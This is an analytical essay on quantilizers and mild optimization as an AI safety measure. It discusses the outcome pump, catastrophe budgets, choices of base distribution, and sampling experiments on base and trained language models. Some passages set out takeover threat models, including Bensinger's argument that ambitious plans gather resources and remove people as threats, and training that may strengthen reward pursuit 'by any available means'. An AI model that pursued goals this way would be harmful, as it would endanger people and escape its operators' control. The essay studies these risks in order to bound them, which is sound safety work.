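Yudkowsky has long used an imaginary device to discuss the strength of optimization separately from the mind that does it. The *outcome pump*, from his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, is a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its user specifies heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. The device makes some futures more likely and others less likely without thinking or wanting anything.

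The pump came up in the 2021 conversation because Ngo hoped that some ways of solving problems would be safer than others, such as having an AI write plans for people to read without carrying them out itself. Yudkowsky asked him to focus on the work being done, not how the AI did it. He argued that a plan people can follow to a very specific future rules out as many other futures as the pump's time machine would. Nate Soares, MIRI's director at the time, compared such plans to lasers, because all their parts have to be directed at the same distant goal. Soares suspected that the real disagreement was over how much people could achieve with looser plans, like those language models write.

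The pump supports premise 3 because an outcome with a probability of one in a trillion requires about 40 bits of narrowing, whatever does the narrowing. Whether powerful plans are dangerous no matter who makes them is a separate question.

The pump also closely resembles a quantilizer. If the specified outcome has probability p with the pump off, turning the pump on makes every future that contains the outcome 1/p times as likely and every other future impossible. A quantilizer does the same to actions if q equals p and its score is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

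Like the quantilizer, the pump preserves the relative probabilities of the options it keeps. In the essay's main example, a man in a wheelchair wants the pump to get his mother out of a burning building. Suppose he asks for her to be far from the building's center. A firefighter could carry her out, or an explosion could throw her out. The pump doesn't make the explosion more likely relative to the rescue, so her chances depend on how likely a rescue already was compared with an explosion.

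In the essay, the time machine also breaks down if the user asks for something too unlikely, and this limit exposes a weakness in the argument against quantilizers. A breakdown ends the resets, just as getting the wish does, so the result depends on which is more likely. If the wish has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and a breakdown has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, the user is about a thousand times as likely to end up with a broken machine. If a breakdown has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, the wish is the likelier result by about the same factor. What the user gets therefore depends on how rare the wish is compared with everything else that would stop the machine, not on the wish's probability alone.

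### From improbable to unsafe

The same holds for a quantilizer. Premises 2 and 3 are about p, the probability of success, but the safety guarantee also depends on c, the probability of catastrophe. The budget condition is p ≥ c/e, where e is the risk the operators tolerate, so the guarantee can cover a task with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success if catastrophe is rare enough. Premise 4 therefore doesn't follow from the premises before it. The argument also needs the premise that catastrophes are more than e times as common as successes under the base distribution.

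Yudkowsky accepted something close to a counterexample to this argument in a conversation with Ngo. He imagined aliens offering a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. In that world, he thought there would be a plausible though uncertain way to survive, by building a shallow system that searched through an enormous number of proof patterns. Such a proof might be very improbable under a base distribution of human proof attempts, but written proof attempts hardly ever cause catastrophes, so selecting among them very strongly could still be safe. He objected that no real pivotal act is like this, and that every task he could think of that would save the world seemed much more dangerous.

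How much the missing premise has to claim depends on the operators' tolerance.

| Tolerated risk of catastrophe (e) | Catastrophes per 1,000 successes that break the budget |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | more than 500 |
| 1 in 20 | more than 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 1 |

If operators are cautious, the argument needs only a fairly weak premise. Catastrophes could be a hundred times rarer than successes and still exceed a risk limit of one in a thousand. But Yudkowsky's standard is far looser. He wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AI that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he expected that anyone who got that far could probably reach 5% with slightly more effort. Under the 50% standard, the argument works only if catastrophes are more than half as common as successes.

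Defenders could argue that successful plans are themselves dangerous. Let r be the share of successful plans, weighted by base probability, that also cause a catastrophe. Then c is at least r × p, so if r is greater than e, the task exceeds the budget whatever the value of p. This would create actual danger as well as the loss of the guarantee. If the score doesn't distinguish harmful successes from harmless ones, a quantilizer that succeeds with probability s causes a catastrophe with probability at least r × s. If r is 90% and the operators tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, they could accept at most about a one-in-900 chance of success.

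Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (MIRI, 2023) makes a claim of this type. Bensinger imagines drawing a random plan from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. Reaching the goal usually takes knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to work if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats, and people are both a resource and a potential threat.

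This would close the gap for Bensinger's distribution, but a quantilizer doesn't use that distribution. His account suggests that human plans would be safer, because people have "hugely overlapping values, thinking styles, and capabilities". The share of successes that are dangerous probably also varies a lot between tasks. The Manhattan Project succeeded by producing a weapon of mass destruction, while the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was harmless.

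In response to the suggestion that developers could simply train an AI on human behaviour, Bensinger argues that a system can predict people without being like a person, just as it can predict clouds without being a cloud. He expects that most systems able to imitate humans at the level of brain emulation would be complex and alien optimizers. This is a serious worry for a quantilizer that samples from a learned model. However, a model that predicts people accurately also reproduces their plans, however strange its internal workings are. The objection therefore depends on the model's plans becoming more dangerous than human ones, most plausibly on tasks that no person has done.

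Another way to close the gap is to argue that c has a floor. People are careless or malicious at some rate, and that rate need not fall as the task gets harder. If c never drops below one in a billion and the tolerance is one in a thousand, every task with a success probability below about one in a million carries more risk than the tolerance allows. The improbability of success then matters to the argument, which it didn't when successful plans were themselves the danger. Cohen and colleagues' analysis of learned imitators gives some reason to expect a floor, since their ideal predictor never rules out that its demonstrators will start to behave in a completely different way.

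However, the floor would be much lower for written proofs than for free action in the world, and a quantilizer would discard any part of it that consisted of low-scoring accidents.

Defenders could also appeal to ignorance about where the harm lies. The adversary in Taylor's optimality theorem can put the greatest harm on the rarest actions, and *Mild optimization* applies the same idea to outcomes that are very improbable if the agent does nothing. An agent that plans for such an adversary will avoid steering too strongly toward these outcomes, even excellent ones. *Mild optimization* notes that penalties on an AI's impact may have a similar problem if good long-run outcomes count as high impact.

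This matters even if no real adversary exists. The operators of a quantilizer must show that c is no more than e × p, which they cannot do by sampling if p is tiny. This version of the argument doesn't require catastrophes to be common, and it seems the easiest to defend. It also changes the conclusion from the claim that a quantilizer strong enough for the task would be unsafe to the claim that its operators could not show it was safe without a good theory of why catastrophes are so rare under their base distribution.

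All of this assumes that p is tiny, but the texts measure improbability differently. *Mild optimization* compares outcomes with what would happen if the agent took a null action, roughly doing nothing, whereas Taylor's bound compares actions with what a trusted source would do. An outcome can have very different probabilities under these two baselines. A new satellite, for example, is very unlikely to reach orbit if everyone at a launch company stays at home, but quite likely to if they all do their usual jobs.

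## Improbable relative to which distribution

The probability of an outcome can vary enormously even among trusted sources, because "what people would do" can mean what one person does in an hour or what a profession does in thirty years. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it warned that quantilization depends strongly on how its designers specify the base distribution. Calling an outcome improbable therefore means little without specifying which people would be acting, how much time they would have and what tools they would use.

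### One text and all the texts that would do

Suppose a proof has 100 sentences, and a mathematician could phrase each of them in ten equally good ways. The proof then has 10¹⁰⁰ versions. If the mathematician has a 10% chance of finding it and every version is equally likely, each version has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰¹. Reaching one particular version would take about 335.5 bits of selection.

A quantilizer doesn't need a particular version. If the score gives every correct proof the same top mark, the correct proofs together fill the top 10% of the ranking, and q = 0.1 is enough. That is about 3.3 bits. The two figures are related by an identity, in which p is the success probability:

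log₂(1/P(text)) = log₂(1/p) + log₂(1/P(text given success)).

Only 3.3 of the 335.5 bits require selection. The other 332.2 describe choices of wording that any writer makes.

Real proofs can be much longer. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A prose version runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge didn't publish it because of its length, according to the Chinese science news site 科学网 in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026). If one line of Lean in a thousand had two equally likely forms, there would be 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ versions of the code, and the published one would have a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, even under a distribution that was certain to produce a proof.

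However, the chance of success depends mainly on how often the source finds any of the ideas that would work. Having many versions of a successful attempt doesn't make success likely, because people can phrase a failed attempt in just as many ways.

The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. The probability it assigns to a known proof is the probability of that exact text, not of producing any correct proof. Researchers estimate the probability of success by sampling many answers and counting the correct ones.

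### Four base distributions for one theorem

*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) examined 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60. A constant 1% chance of being settled each year, or an average wait of 100 years, fitted the data reasonably well.

Hisano and Sornette put little trust in this figure. The number of mathematicians grew greatly over the period, the list probably leaves out many conjectures that were settled within a few decades, and other waiting-time distributions fitted about equally well. Individual waits also vary a lot. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists eight years for the Adams conjecture and 78 for the Heawood conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and took 167 years to prove, according to MoveTheNeedle.news'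 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). If 1% of open conjectures were settled each year, about 19% would stay open that long.

The probabilities below are illustrative. Suppose a field has a 1% chance of proving a particular theorem in any given year, and 100 specialists, or one person in 80 million, are working on it. If nobody else has any chance, each specialist has about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year. Suppose also that a working year has 2,000 hours and that each hour is equally likely to bring success.

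| Base distribution | Success probability | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| A random person for an hour | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | about 51 |
| A specialist for a year | 1 in 10,000 | about 13 |
| The 100 specialists for 30 years | 26% | about 2 |
| All of humanity for a century | 63% | about 0.7 |

The theorem is the same in every row, but the choice of people and time changes the selection required by about 50 bits.

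Even "a specialist" could mean several things. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check. The mathematicians who contributed the problems guessed how long the most capable person would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving each one. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. At a constant rate, a 50% chance in ten years is about 7% a year, which needs about 4 bits instead of 13. The contributors generally stressed that their guesses might be no better than noise. Operators also may not know in advance who the most capable person is.

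The base distribution also depends on the tools people use. In February 2026 Epoch AI added to its collection the problem of finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Less than six months later, an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. A base distribution of "what mathematicians do" now includes work like this. That raises the success probability, but it also means that operators who trust the distribution are trusting the AI in it. It may not be possible to separate the human and AI contributions. One of the mathematicians who solved another problem in the collection, about the Mathieu group M23, said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning.

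### What a wider distribution does to the guarantee

More people working for longer also cause more harm. If the operators tolerate a risk of one in a thousand, a task meets that limit only if p/c is at least 1,000.

Suppose that every person, specialist or not, has a 1 in 10 trillion chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. With eight billion people, the chance of at least one such catastrophe over a century is about 8%.

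| Base distribution | Catastrophe probability c | p/c | Fits the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random person for an hour | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 12 | No |
| A specialist for a year | 10⁻¹³ | 1 billion | Yes |
| The 100 specialists for 30 years | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 860 million | Yes |
| All of humanity for a century | about 8% | about 8 | No |

Replacing a random person with a specialist greatly increases p/c, because it raises the chance of a proof far more than the chance of harm. Going from one specialist to the whole field saves 11 bits but leaves p/c almost unchanged, since success and harm both grow roughly in proportion to the work done.

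A quantilizer needs about the same total amount of work whether it samples single years of specialist work or thirty-year histories of the field. It needs about 10,000 single-year samples, or only about four histories that each contain 3,000 years of specialist work, for a total of about 12,000 years. Within each history, the specialists discard the failed attempts themselves.

Expanding to all of humanity is not worthwhile. Although the extra seventy years add some chance of a proof, the other eight billion people add only harm. Even without any selection, the 8% risk is about 80 times what the operators tolerate.

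These results depend on what a sample contains. If it contains only the papers that people write, it leaves out most of the wars and crimes of a century, and c may be much lower. The results also depend on harm growing in proportion to the number of people. Colleagues can catch each other's mistakes, which would make a group less harmful than the same people working separately, but rival groups can push each other into risks that no member would take alone.

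Wide distributions are also much harder to measure. Carey noted that the quantilizers in the three simulated tasks had only samples from the base distribution. Operators could collect millions of hours of individual work, but there are few thirty-year histories of research fields and only a handful of well-documented centuries. They could estimate the risk from one specialist's year and multiply, but that would miss any harm that comes from how people interact.

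### When the predictor is too accurate

An online discussion of Taylor's design raised a different problem. Suppose the base distribution comes from a machine-learning model that predicts one person extremely well. If the model assigns a probability of 99.9999% to the person doing X, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will do X at least 99.99% of the time, even if every alternative scores better, so it will just imitate the person. A less accurate model would spread its probability more widely, but the spread would reflect the model's limitations rather than anything about the person.

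That kind of spread can be useless. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a person and an AI that can both solve Sudoku puzzles, although the AI can't use the person's method. If the AI learns to imitate how the person fills in the grid, it will rarely produce a solution. Suppose 50 squares are empty and the imitation has an independent 80% chance of getting each one right. It then completes the puzzle about once in 70,000 attempts, so getting a solution this way takes about 16 bits of optimization, while the person needs almost none.

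A reply in the online discussion, which its author didn't consider a great answer, was that there are many plans people could have made but didn't, often because they happened to think of something else, not because they rejected them as bad. A designer could therefore vary the person's starting state and collect the actions the model predicts from each one. If the person is choosing from a list, the designer could change the order of the options. If the person is acting in the physical world, the designer could model them as feeling slightly warmer or colder, or as having just thought of some random words.

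This works mathematically even if the person is completely predictable, as long as the designer leaves the starting state open. The probability of an action is then the share of starting states that lead to it, and the success probability is the share that lead to success. Likewise, if a designer picks one of 10,000 fully predictable specialists at random, and exactly one of them would find the proof, the success probability is 1 in 10,000.

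It is hard to choose what to vary. In the reply's own example, changing the temperature would spoil a decision about whether to wear a jacket. Reordering a list is better because it affects what the person notices without changing which option is best. But such changes can only bring out ideas already within the person's reach. For example, warming the room won't enable someone who knows no number theory to prove a theorem about primes.

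Taylor's bound still holds, but relative to the new distribution, so the operators need to know how often the person causes harm across all the varied states. Strong selection could pick out a very rare state in which the person's judgement fails. The reply therefore seems adequate for modest selection over ordinary variations, but it doesn't support forty bits of selection.

### Move 37

A model of many people assigns probability to a range of actions, partly because any of those people could be the one acting. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, included such a model. Its developers trained a network to predict players' moves from 30 million positions in 160,000 games, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*.

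AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game against Lee was famously strange and strong. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000, or about 13 bits. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, told Google Arts & Culture that no experienced player would ever have chosen it. But in the fourth game Lee played a winning move, move 78, that had the same odds.

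AlphaGo chose move 37 by combining the probability that a human would play each move with its own estimate of how good the move was, not by quantilizing. Bailey explains in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low probability. A quantilizer with q = 1/10,000 would also have played move 37 if it had ranked that move first. If other available moves were just as good, a larger q would have been enough to find a move of that quality, so 13 bits is an upper limit on the selection needed.

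For an action that could do real harm, 13 bits might still be few enough for operators to check. With q = 1/10,000 and a tolerance of one in a thousand, they would need c to be at most one in ten million. Showing this would take about 30 million harmless samples, about as many as there are positions in AlphaGo's training data. Collecting that many is feasible for short actions that people take often, but not for research projects that last years.

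Move 37 is only one data point, and it is famous because it was so unusual. Its probability also comes from a model of how players choose moves during ordinary games. A team of professionals who studied the same position for a week might have been much more likely to find it.

### Every plausible distribution, or only some

The argument against quantilizers requires success to be vanishingly unlikely under *any* base distribution that people could trust. Taken literally, a single exception refutes it. A distribution that always returns a known solution would be an exception, but nobody could write it down without having already solved the problem. A fair exception must be a distribution that operators can specify without knowing the answer and have good reason to believe rarely leads to catastrophe.

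A community of specialists seems to be a suitable base distribution for proving a major theorem. Operators can identify the specialists by their past work, and writing proofs is fairly harmless. If the theorem is like those mathematicians have settled before, the specialists' chance of proving it within a few decades is not tiny. At least some major scientific results therefore don't require more optimization than a human-like base distribution safely allows, though most surely would if the base distribution were a random person working for an hour.

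Defenders could reply that nobody can draw samples from thirty years of a research field. An AI would have to imitate the specialists well enough to complete a long project, and the Sudoku example shows how far an imitator's success rate can fall below that of the people it copies. This objection is reasonable, but it changes the claim, because the improbability would then come from the limits of current imitators, which can improve, rather than from how rarely people succeed.

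The claim is harder to refute for a pivotal act, because no community has a record of performing one and so there is no base rate to start from. Time may also be short. If the first developer's lead lasts only two years, as Yudkowsky expected, the 100 specialists in the illustration would have only a 2% chance of proving their theorem in that time. A 2% chance still corresponds to less than six bits of optimization, but a plan to stop every AI developer in the world could cause a catastrophe in far more ways than a proof could. A wider group might make such a plan more likely to succeed and still leave it outside the budget.

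## What repeated sampling shows about the reach of a base model

A language model trained to predict human writing is the closest thing to a human-like base distribution that is easy to sample from. When a computer can check the answers to a task, researchers can estimate the model's probability of success directly by sampling many answers and counting the correct ones. Most researchers who have done this wanted to know whether further training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable, but their results also show how many bits of selection separate a base model from correct answers to hard problems.

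### Attempts and bits

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Best-of-k sampling would succeed equally often if its score always ranked correct answers above wrong ones. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the m correct ones. They then calculate what fraction of all possible sets of k samples would include a correct answer:

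pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Drawing k samples provides log₂ k bits of optimization. If they all fail, the probability of success per sample could still be somewhat higher than 1/k, because the failures may have been bad luck.

| Samples (k) | Bits | If all k fail, the success probability is probably below |
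|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1 in 6 |
| 256 | 8 | 1 in 86 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 in 342 |
| 16,384 | 14 | about 1 in 5,500 |

"Probably" here means with 95% confidence.

### Base models catch up

Developers often improve a base model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. In mathematics, the base models were LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school arithmetic to the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. The study drew up to 1,024 samples per problem on the AIME and 128 on most of the larger benchmarks.

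The trained models were well ahead on a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. One experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on 821 competition problems:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
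| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On these problems, eight bits of selection with a perfect checker did far more for the base model than 450 steps of training.

The evidence that base models catch up with trained models is stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms. On the same 821 problems, the models trained with three of them matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six trained models were slightly ahead.

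The base and trained models also solve mostly the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a different pair of models, tested on about fifty consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

### Lucky answers

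A model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, and the more attempts it makes, the more likely this is to happen at least once. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost always.

Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand, following Brown and colleagues' earlier study of repeated sampling, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They first removed the AIME problems that the base model sometimes got right without writing out any reasoning, which left 18. They then read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest of these, which the model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved seven of the hardest problems. One was too unclear to judge, and five of the other six had at least one sound derivation. On the school arithmetic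 benchmark, 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had solved had at least one sound derivation.

These checks cover only a few dozen problems. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the programming curves had the same shape as those in mathematics.

### Problems that only the trained model solved

Other researchers argued that longer training does extend a model's reach. The main example was *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with *ProRL*, then compared the ProRL models with their starting model using far more samples, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and up to 16,384 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles.

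Out of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model had missed, and missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these differences are noise, because if a question's success probability is close to 1/k, the same model can easily solve it in one batch of k samples and miss it in another. But noise alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

The result on puzzles varies widely by task. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% in a single attempt and the starting model 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of samples tested. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL led 28% to 4% on one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% after 1,024.

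Work from 2026 is similarly divided, though in mathematics most of it agrees with Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a small base model solved, within 64 samples, all 29 of the arithmetic problems that it had got right only after training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems. With one attempt, the trained version solved about 20% and the base model 10%, but with 256 attempts both solved about 61%. Going from 128 to 256 attempts added nine percentage points to the base model's score. If its wrong answers were spread evenly over the thousand possible answers, luck alone would account for nearly six of those points.

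The pattern seems to persist at larger scale. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. They concluded that training first brings out dormant ways of reasoning and then makes the model use them more consistently.

Other evidence, mostly from outside pure mathematics, indicates that training can extend a model's reach beyond that of its base model. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 samples, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The trained model also did better with eight samples than the starting model did with 256. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information, and the trained model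 did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave models a search tool and 64 attempts per question. On 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the starting model never had and failed one that the starting model had solved. In mathematics, which the training didn't cover, it gained three and lost three. The mathematics result suggests how much scores can vary by chance, so the search result is weak evidence that training extended what the model could solve.

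The divide may exist because improvements on single steps multiply over a long chain. A model that gets each of twenty steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any of these experiments to detect. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument and supports it by training models only on single steps and testing them on problems that combine several.

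Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as beyond a model's reach. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every correct text some non-zero probability, so no solution is impossible for it. A model trained with the paper's method solved three AIME problems that neither the base model nor a conventionally trained model solved, but this shows only that the other two were unlikely to solve them. The starting model in *AuXSpec* probably had less than a 1 in 86 chance of solving each of the 33 problems, so solving them could take seven bits of optimization or seventy. The gap between the two models was also still narrowing at 256 samples.

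The important difference between a quantilizer's selection and training is that training has no fixed cap on the density ratio. Suppose a base model fails to solve a problem in 1,024 attempts, and the trained model then solves it half the time. Training has probably made success at least 170 times as likely, and it could have increased the probability of a harmful behavior, such as pursuing reward by any available means, just as much. Operators could adopt the trained model as a new base distribution, but they would need a new estimate of its catastrophe probability. Where the base model can solve the same problems within a few hundred samples, they can get the answers by selection and keep Taylor's bound.

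### Sharpening a base model without training

If training mostly makes a model's existing good answers more likely, a better sampling method might do the same. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this idea using *power sampling*, which raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gave three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, power sampling would change them to about 87%, 11% and 2%.

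Doing this exactly would require listing every possible answer, which nobody can do. The algorithm instead picks a random point in a draft answer, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing how likely the two versions are. The method generates about nine times as much text as ordinary sampling, but it needs no training or answer checker.

The table gives accuracy on a single final answer. MATH500 contains mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains programming problems. Low-temperature sampling is a standard method that favours more likely words at each step.

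| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling nearly matched training in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the training hadn't covered. But low-temperature sampling alone provided most of the improvement over the base model. The training also barely improved Phi in mathematics, so it was easy to beat there.

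The method worked less well on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that on the AIME it gave no consistent improvement over always choosing the most likely next word. On MATH500 it raised accuracy, but with eight attempts per problem it solved 400 of the 500 problems, while ordinary sampling solved 408.

That result fits the way power sampling moves probability toward answers that are already common. This makes a model more consistent but does not make rare successes easier to find. A harmful text becomes more likely only if it was already unusually likely under the base model. Power sampling therefore supports the view that base models can already solve many moderately hard problems, but it does not help a model reach an outcome with a probability of one in a trillion.

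### Why selection depends on coverage

Selection can only return an answer that the base model produces. Researchers call the probability a model gives to good answers its *coverage*. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how coverage limits best-of-n sampling.

A base model's coverage can be measured by comparing it with an ideal policy that gives good answers. The strictest measure considered here is the largest ratio of the ideal policy's density to the base model's, and a larger ratio means worse coverage. Suppose the ideal policy draws from the base model but keeps only correct answers, which have a total base probability p. Each correct answer then becomes 1/p times as likely, so the measure equals 1/p.

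Best-of-n sampling can fail to return a correct answer in two ways. It may draw no correct answer, with probability of about e^(−np), where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. It may also draw a correct answer but select a wrong one because of an error in the score. Huang and colleagues bound the loss from the second failure by a multiple of √n × ε, where ε is the root-mean-square error of the score under the base model.

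Suppose that p is 1 in 100 and ε is 0.01, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. If we ignore constant factors, the two losses are as follows:

| Samples (n) | Chance of drawing no correct answer | Possible loss from errors in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0.10 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 1.00 |

The best of these choices is 300 samples. Beyond that, each extra sample does more to expose errors in the score than to find good answers. Huang and colleagues saw this on school arithmetic problems, where accuracy rose and then fell as they drew more samples. Pass@k never falls with more samples because it assumes a perfect checker.

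They also designed a method that avoids the decline. It sets a threshold and weights each answer above it by how far its score exceeds the threshold. Like a quantilizer, this caps the density ratio, but the ratio rises gradually with the score instead of jumping at a cutoff. The method's error is within a constant factor of √(ε²/p) in this example, and no selection method can guarantee much better.

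For a task with a success probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, a useful guarantee of this type therefore needs ε well below 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. If the score is usually exact but occasionally completely wrong, it must be wrong on fewer than one answer in a trillion. A proof checker might meet that standard, but a model that predicts whether a plan would work in the world almost certainly would not.

Coverage also depends on the text a model learned from. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) imagine training data in which 10% of the responses to a problem are correct. The model learns to imitate the data but produces some responses much too rarely. If these make up 2% of the data and, in the worst case, are all correct, the model has effectively lost a fifth of the correct responses.

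The same reasoning gives much less assurance when success is rare. If only one response in a trillion is correct, a model could imitate all the others perfectly and still never produce a correct one. Chen and colleagues prove that learning to predict text can give good coverage of the data faster than the usual measure of prediction error would suggest. But they assume that good responses are reasonably likely in the data, and they think a model is unlikely to cover a task otherwise.

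Training on a teacher's solutions can give a model abilities that its pretraining data did not. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than its base model at every k they tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) improved pass@k for k up to 256 by giving a model a few of a teacher's solutions to problems at the edge of its ability. Both methods require someone or something to have already solved the training problems.

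### From fourteen bits to forty

The largest of these experiments used 16,384 samples per problem, which is 14 bits of optimization. The one-in-a-trillion outcomes in the argument against quantilizers need about 40 bits, so testing a base model that far would take about 67 million times as many samples. The existing curves give little guidance about what such a test would find, because a benchmark's score reaches 100% once a model has solved every problem, whether or not it could solve harder ones.

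The problems also have known answers. Contest organizers choose problems that talented students can solve in a few hours, and a base model has probably read thousands of similar solutions, so its success on them is a poor guide to how it would do on research that nobody has done. But most of the models in these experiments are small and well behind the best current systems. AI has since helped to solve open problems in mathematics, although a finished proof doesn't show how likely any base model was to produce it.

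The results count against one version of the argument, in which a low success rate on a single attempt proves that a task needs dangerous amounts of optimization. Many problems that a base model almost always gets wrong need fewer than ten bits of selection to solve. In written mathematics and programs run in isolation, a wrong answer does almost no harm and a computer can reject it, so ten bits seems well within a cautious limit.

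For most other tasks, operators also need to know the catastrophe probability c, because the budget depends on it as well as on the success probability p. Pass@k measures only p, and none of these experiments measured c. A pretrained model has learned from fraudulent and malicious writing as well as from careful work, and Cohen and colleagues showed that it can give too much probability to things that trusted people would never do.

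Sampling settings change the base distribution. In many of these tests, including those of Yue and colleagues, the sampler discarded the least likely next words at every step, which together held up to about 5% of the probability. A correct solution that needs one of those words cannot appear, however many samples researchers draw. The same setting removes some rare harmful outputs, but a dangerous plan can still appear if each of its words is likely enough to be kept.

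## What happens when a large task is split into steps

In the repeated-sampling experiments, every sample was a complete answer, and a failed one contributed nothing to the next. People usually work on large problems by taking a step, checking whether it helped, and building on it if it did. This suggests a reply to the argument against quantilizers. A breakthrough may be extremely improbable as a whole and still consist of steps that are each fairly likely, so an agent might reach it by selecting mildly at each of many steps. The reply is right about how much searching the agent has to do, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on the amount of searching.

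### Twenty steps

Suppose a task takes twenty steps, and a trusted person has a 1 in 32 chance of doing the right thing at each one. The probability that they get all twenty right is (1/32)²⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in a million trillion trillion.

An agent that can judge only finished attempts needs about 2¹⁰⁰ of them, which would take about 40 billion years at a trillion attempts per second. If the agent can check each step before taking the next, it needs about 32 tries per step. All 20 steps then take 640 tries on average, and a little over a thousand would be enough 99% of the time.

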